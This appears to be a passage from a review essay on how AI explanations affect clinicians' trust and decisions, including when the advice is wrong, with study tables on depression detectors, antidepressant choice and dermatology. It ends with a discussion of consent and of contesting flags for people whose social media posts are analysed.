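A social media detector, by contrast, has the free text but no questionnaire. The clinic's patients had also asked for treatment and could expect an interview, while a detector may score people who don't know about it and whom no clinician will meet. Psychologists already know what a high PHQ-9 score means, but they have no such experience with a SHAP value for the word "diagnosed". The study had five participants, four of whom already used generative AI privately, so it is better evidence of how trust can form than of how common it is. Kelly did not measure whether the psychologists' decisions improved.

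In *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024), ten students, nine of them doctoral, judged four recorded interviews. Some worked without AI, some saw the AI's estimated probability of depression, and some also saw explanations. More explanation increased trust but made the system more complex to use. Each group had only three or four people, and the AI's output was consistent with the speaker's questionnaire score in all four recordings, so participants had no AI errors to catch.

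Explanations don't reliably raise clinicians' trust. Kelly reports mixed results from a larger review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase trust, while confusing ones can have no effect or lower it.

Clinicians may follow wrong AI advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them.

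### Decisions when the advice is wrong

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference for decisions in depression care. In its experiment, 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Each clinician made five choices alone and twelve with a recommendation, which was wrong in four cases. The choices they made alone scored 0.357 on average.

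| Explanation shown with the recommendation | Score, correct recommendation | Score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A placebo: "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules, such as sedating drugs for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations significantly improved clinicians' choices when the recommendation was correct. Clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation was explained with facts from the patient's history, the format most like a LIME or SHAP list, and they did significantly worse than when they worked alone. But they also did badly when a wrong recommendation had no explanation, and the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap. So the experiment shows that this kind of explanation didn't protect clinicians from bad advice,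 but it doesn't show that the explanation made the advice more harmful.

Jacobs and colleagues simulated the recommendations, so the explanations did not describe how any real model worked. Faithful explanations might do better. A clinician who sees that the word "diagnosed" produced most of a depression score has a reason to discount the score, but this experiment could not test whether clinicians would.

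Later work mostly supports this. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers thirteen studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, though experts were less susceptible. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two experiments on explanations. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs made physicians more accurate but led them to rely on the models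 when they shouldn't have.

### Highlights and written explanations compared

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how highlights and written explanations affect decisions about skin images. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether marks on the skin were melanoma or harmless moles. Each person saw twelve images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's prediction.

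| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with a heatmap of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with an LLM-written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The LLM's explanations still had the best average result, a gain of 7.7 points, because the AI was right on about five in six images. An average gain in accuracy can therefore hide an increase in the number of AI errors people accept. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, the results imply that the LLM's explanations would beat the prediction alone only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Some detectors of mental health risk are less accurate than that, including Preiss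 and Chen's suicide-risk classifier, which chose the right level for 51% of posts.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in harder cases. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. A simpler reason may be that the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. But medical students working on the same cases deferred to the AI more, which supports the idea that training helps.

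The LLM's explanations raised physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with about 26 for the prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. When physicians saw the AI's answer and the LLM's explanation before judging for themselves, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to their own diagnosis first, although average accuracy was about the same in either order.

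A comparable experiment on depression detectors would show clinicians a mix of posts that the detector had labelled correctly and incorrectly. Each post would come with highlights, a rationale or no explanation. The researchers would measure how often clinicians accepted incorrect labels separately from how often they accepted correct ones. Some of the errors should come from the detector relying on a shortcut such as the word "diagnosed", which faithful highlights ought to reveal but a rationale about insomnia ought to hide.

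### The people whose posts are analysed

Researchers often use people's data without asking for their consent. The PIFU protocol requires informed consent from the clinicians who rate the explanations, but doesn't mention consent from the people who wrote the posts. In Kelly's study, the model's training data came from patients' records. The regional council approved this use, and separate consent wasn't needed because the study was a secondary analysis. The teenagers in Ding and colleagues' study donated their own Instagram messages, so researchers can ask for consent even when the text is very private.

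None of the studies above showed an explanation to someone a detector had flagged. The nearest evidence, from Xu and colleagues' untrained participants, is discouraging because the LLM's explanations misled them most when the AI was wrong. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, these participants also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. However, people know more about their own lives than those participants knew about a stranger's skin. Someone flagged for a post about a sister's diagnosis would see the mistake at once if the explanation identified the post and the word that led to the flag.

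A plausible but unfaithful explanation can lead users to argue about the wrong words when they contest a label. Suppose the toy detector flags the post "I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep". If the explanation is a rationale about insomnia, the user might reply that they have a new baby, but the flag remains even if a reviewer accepts this and removes "cannot sleep". If the explanation highlights "diagnosed", the user can reply that the diagnosis was asthma, and removing that word clears the flag.

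An interface could support this by showing the posts behind a flag, letting the person mark any that are jokes, quotations or about someone else, and running the detector again without those posts. To object to the analysis itself, people need to know that a detector is analyzing their posts and have a way to refuse, and an explanation of the score provides neither.
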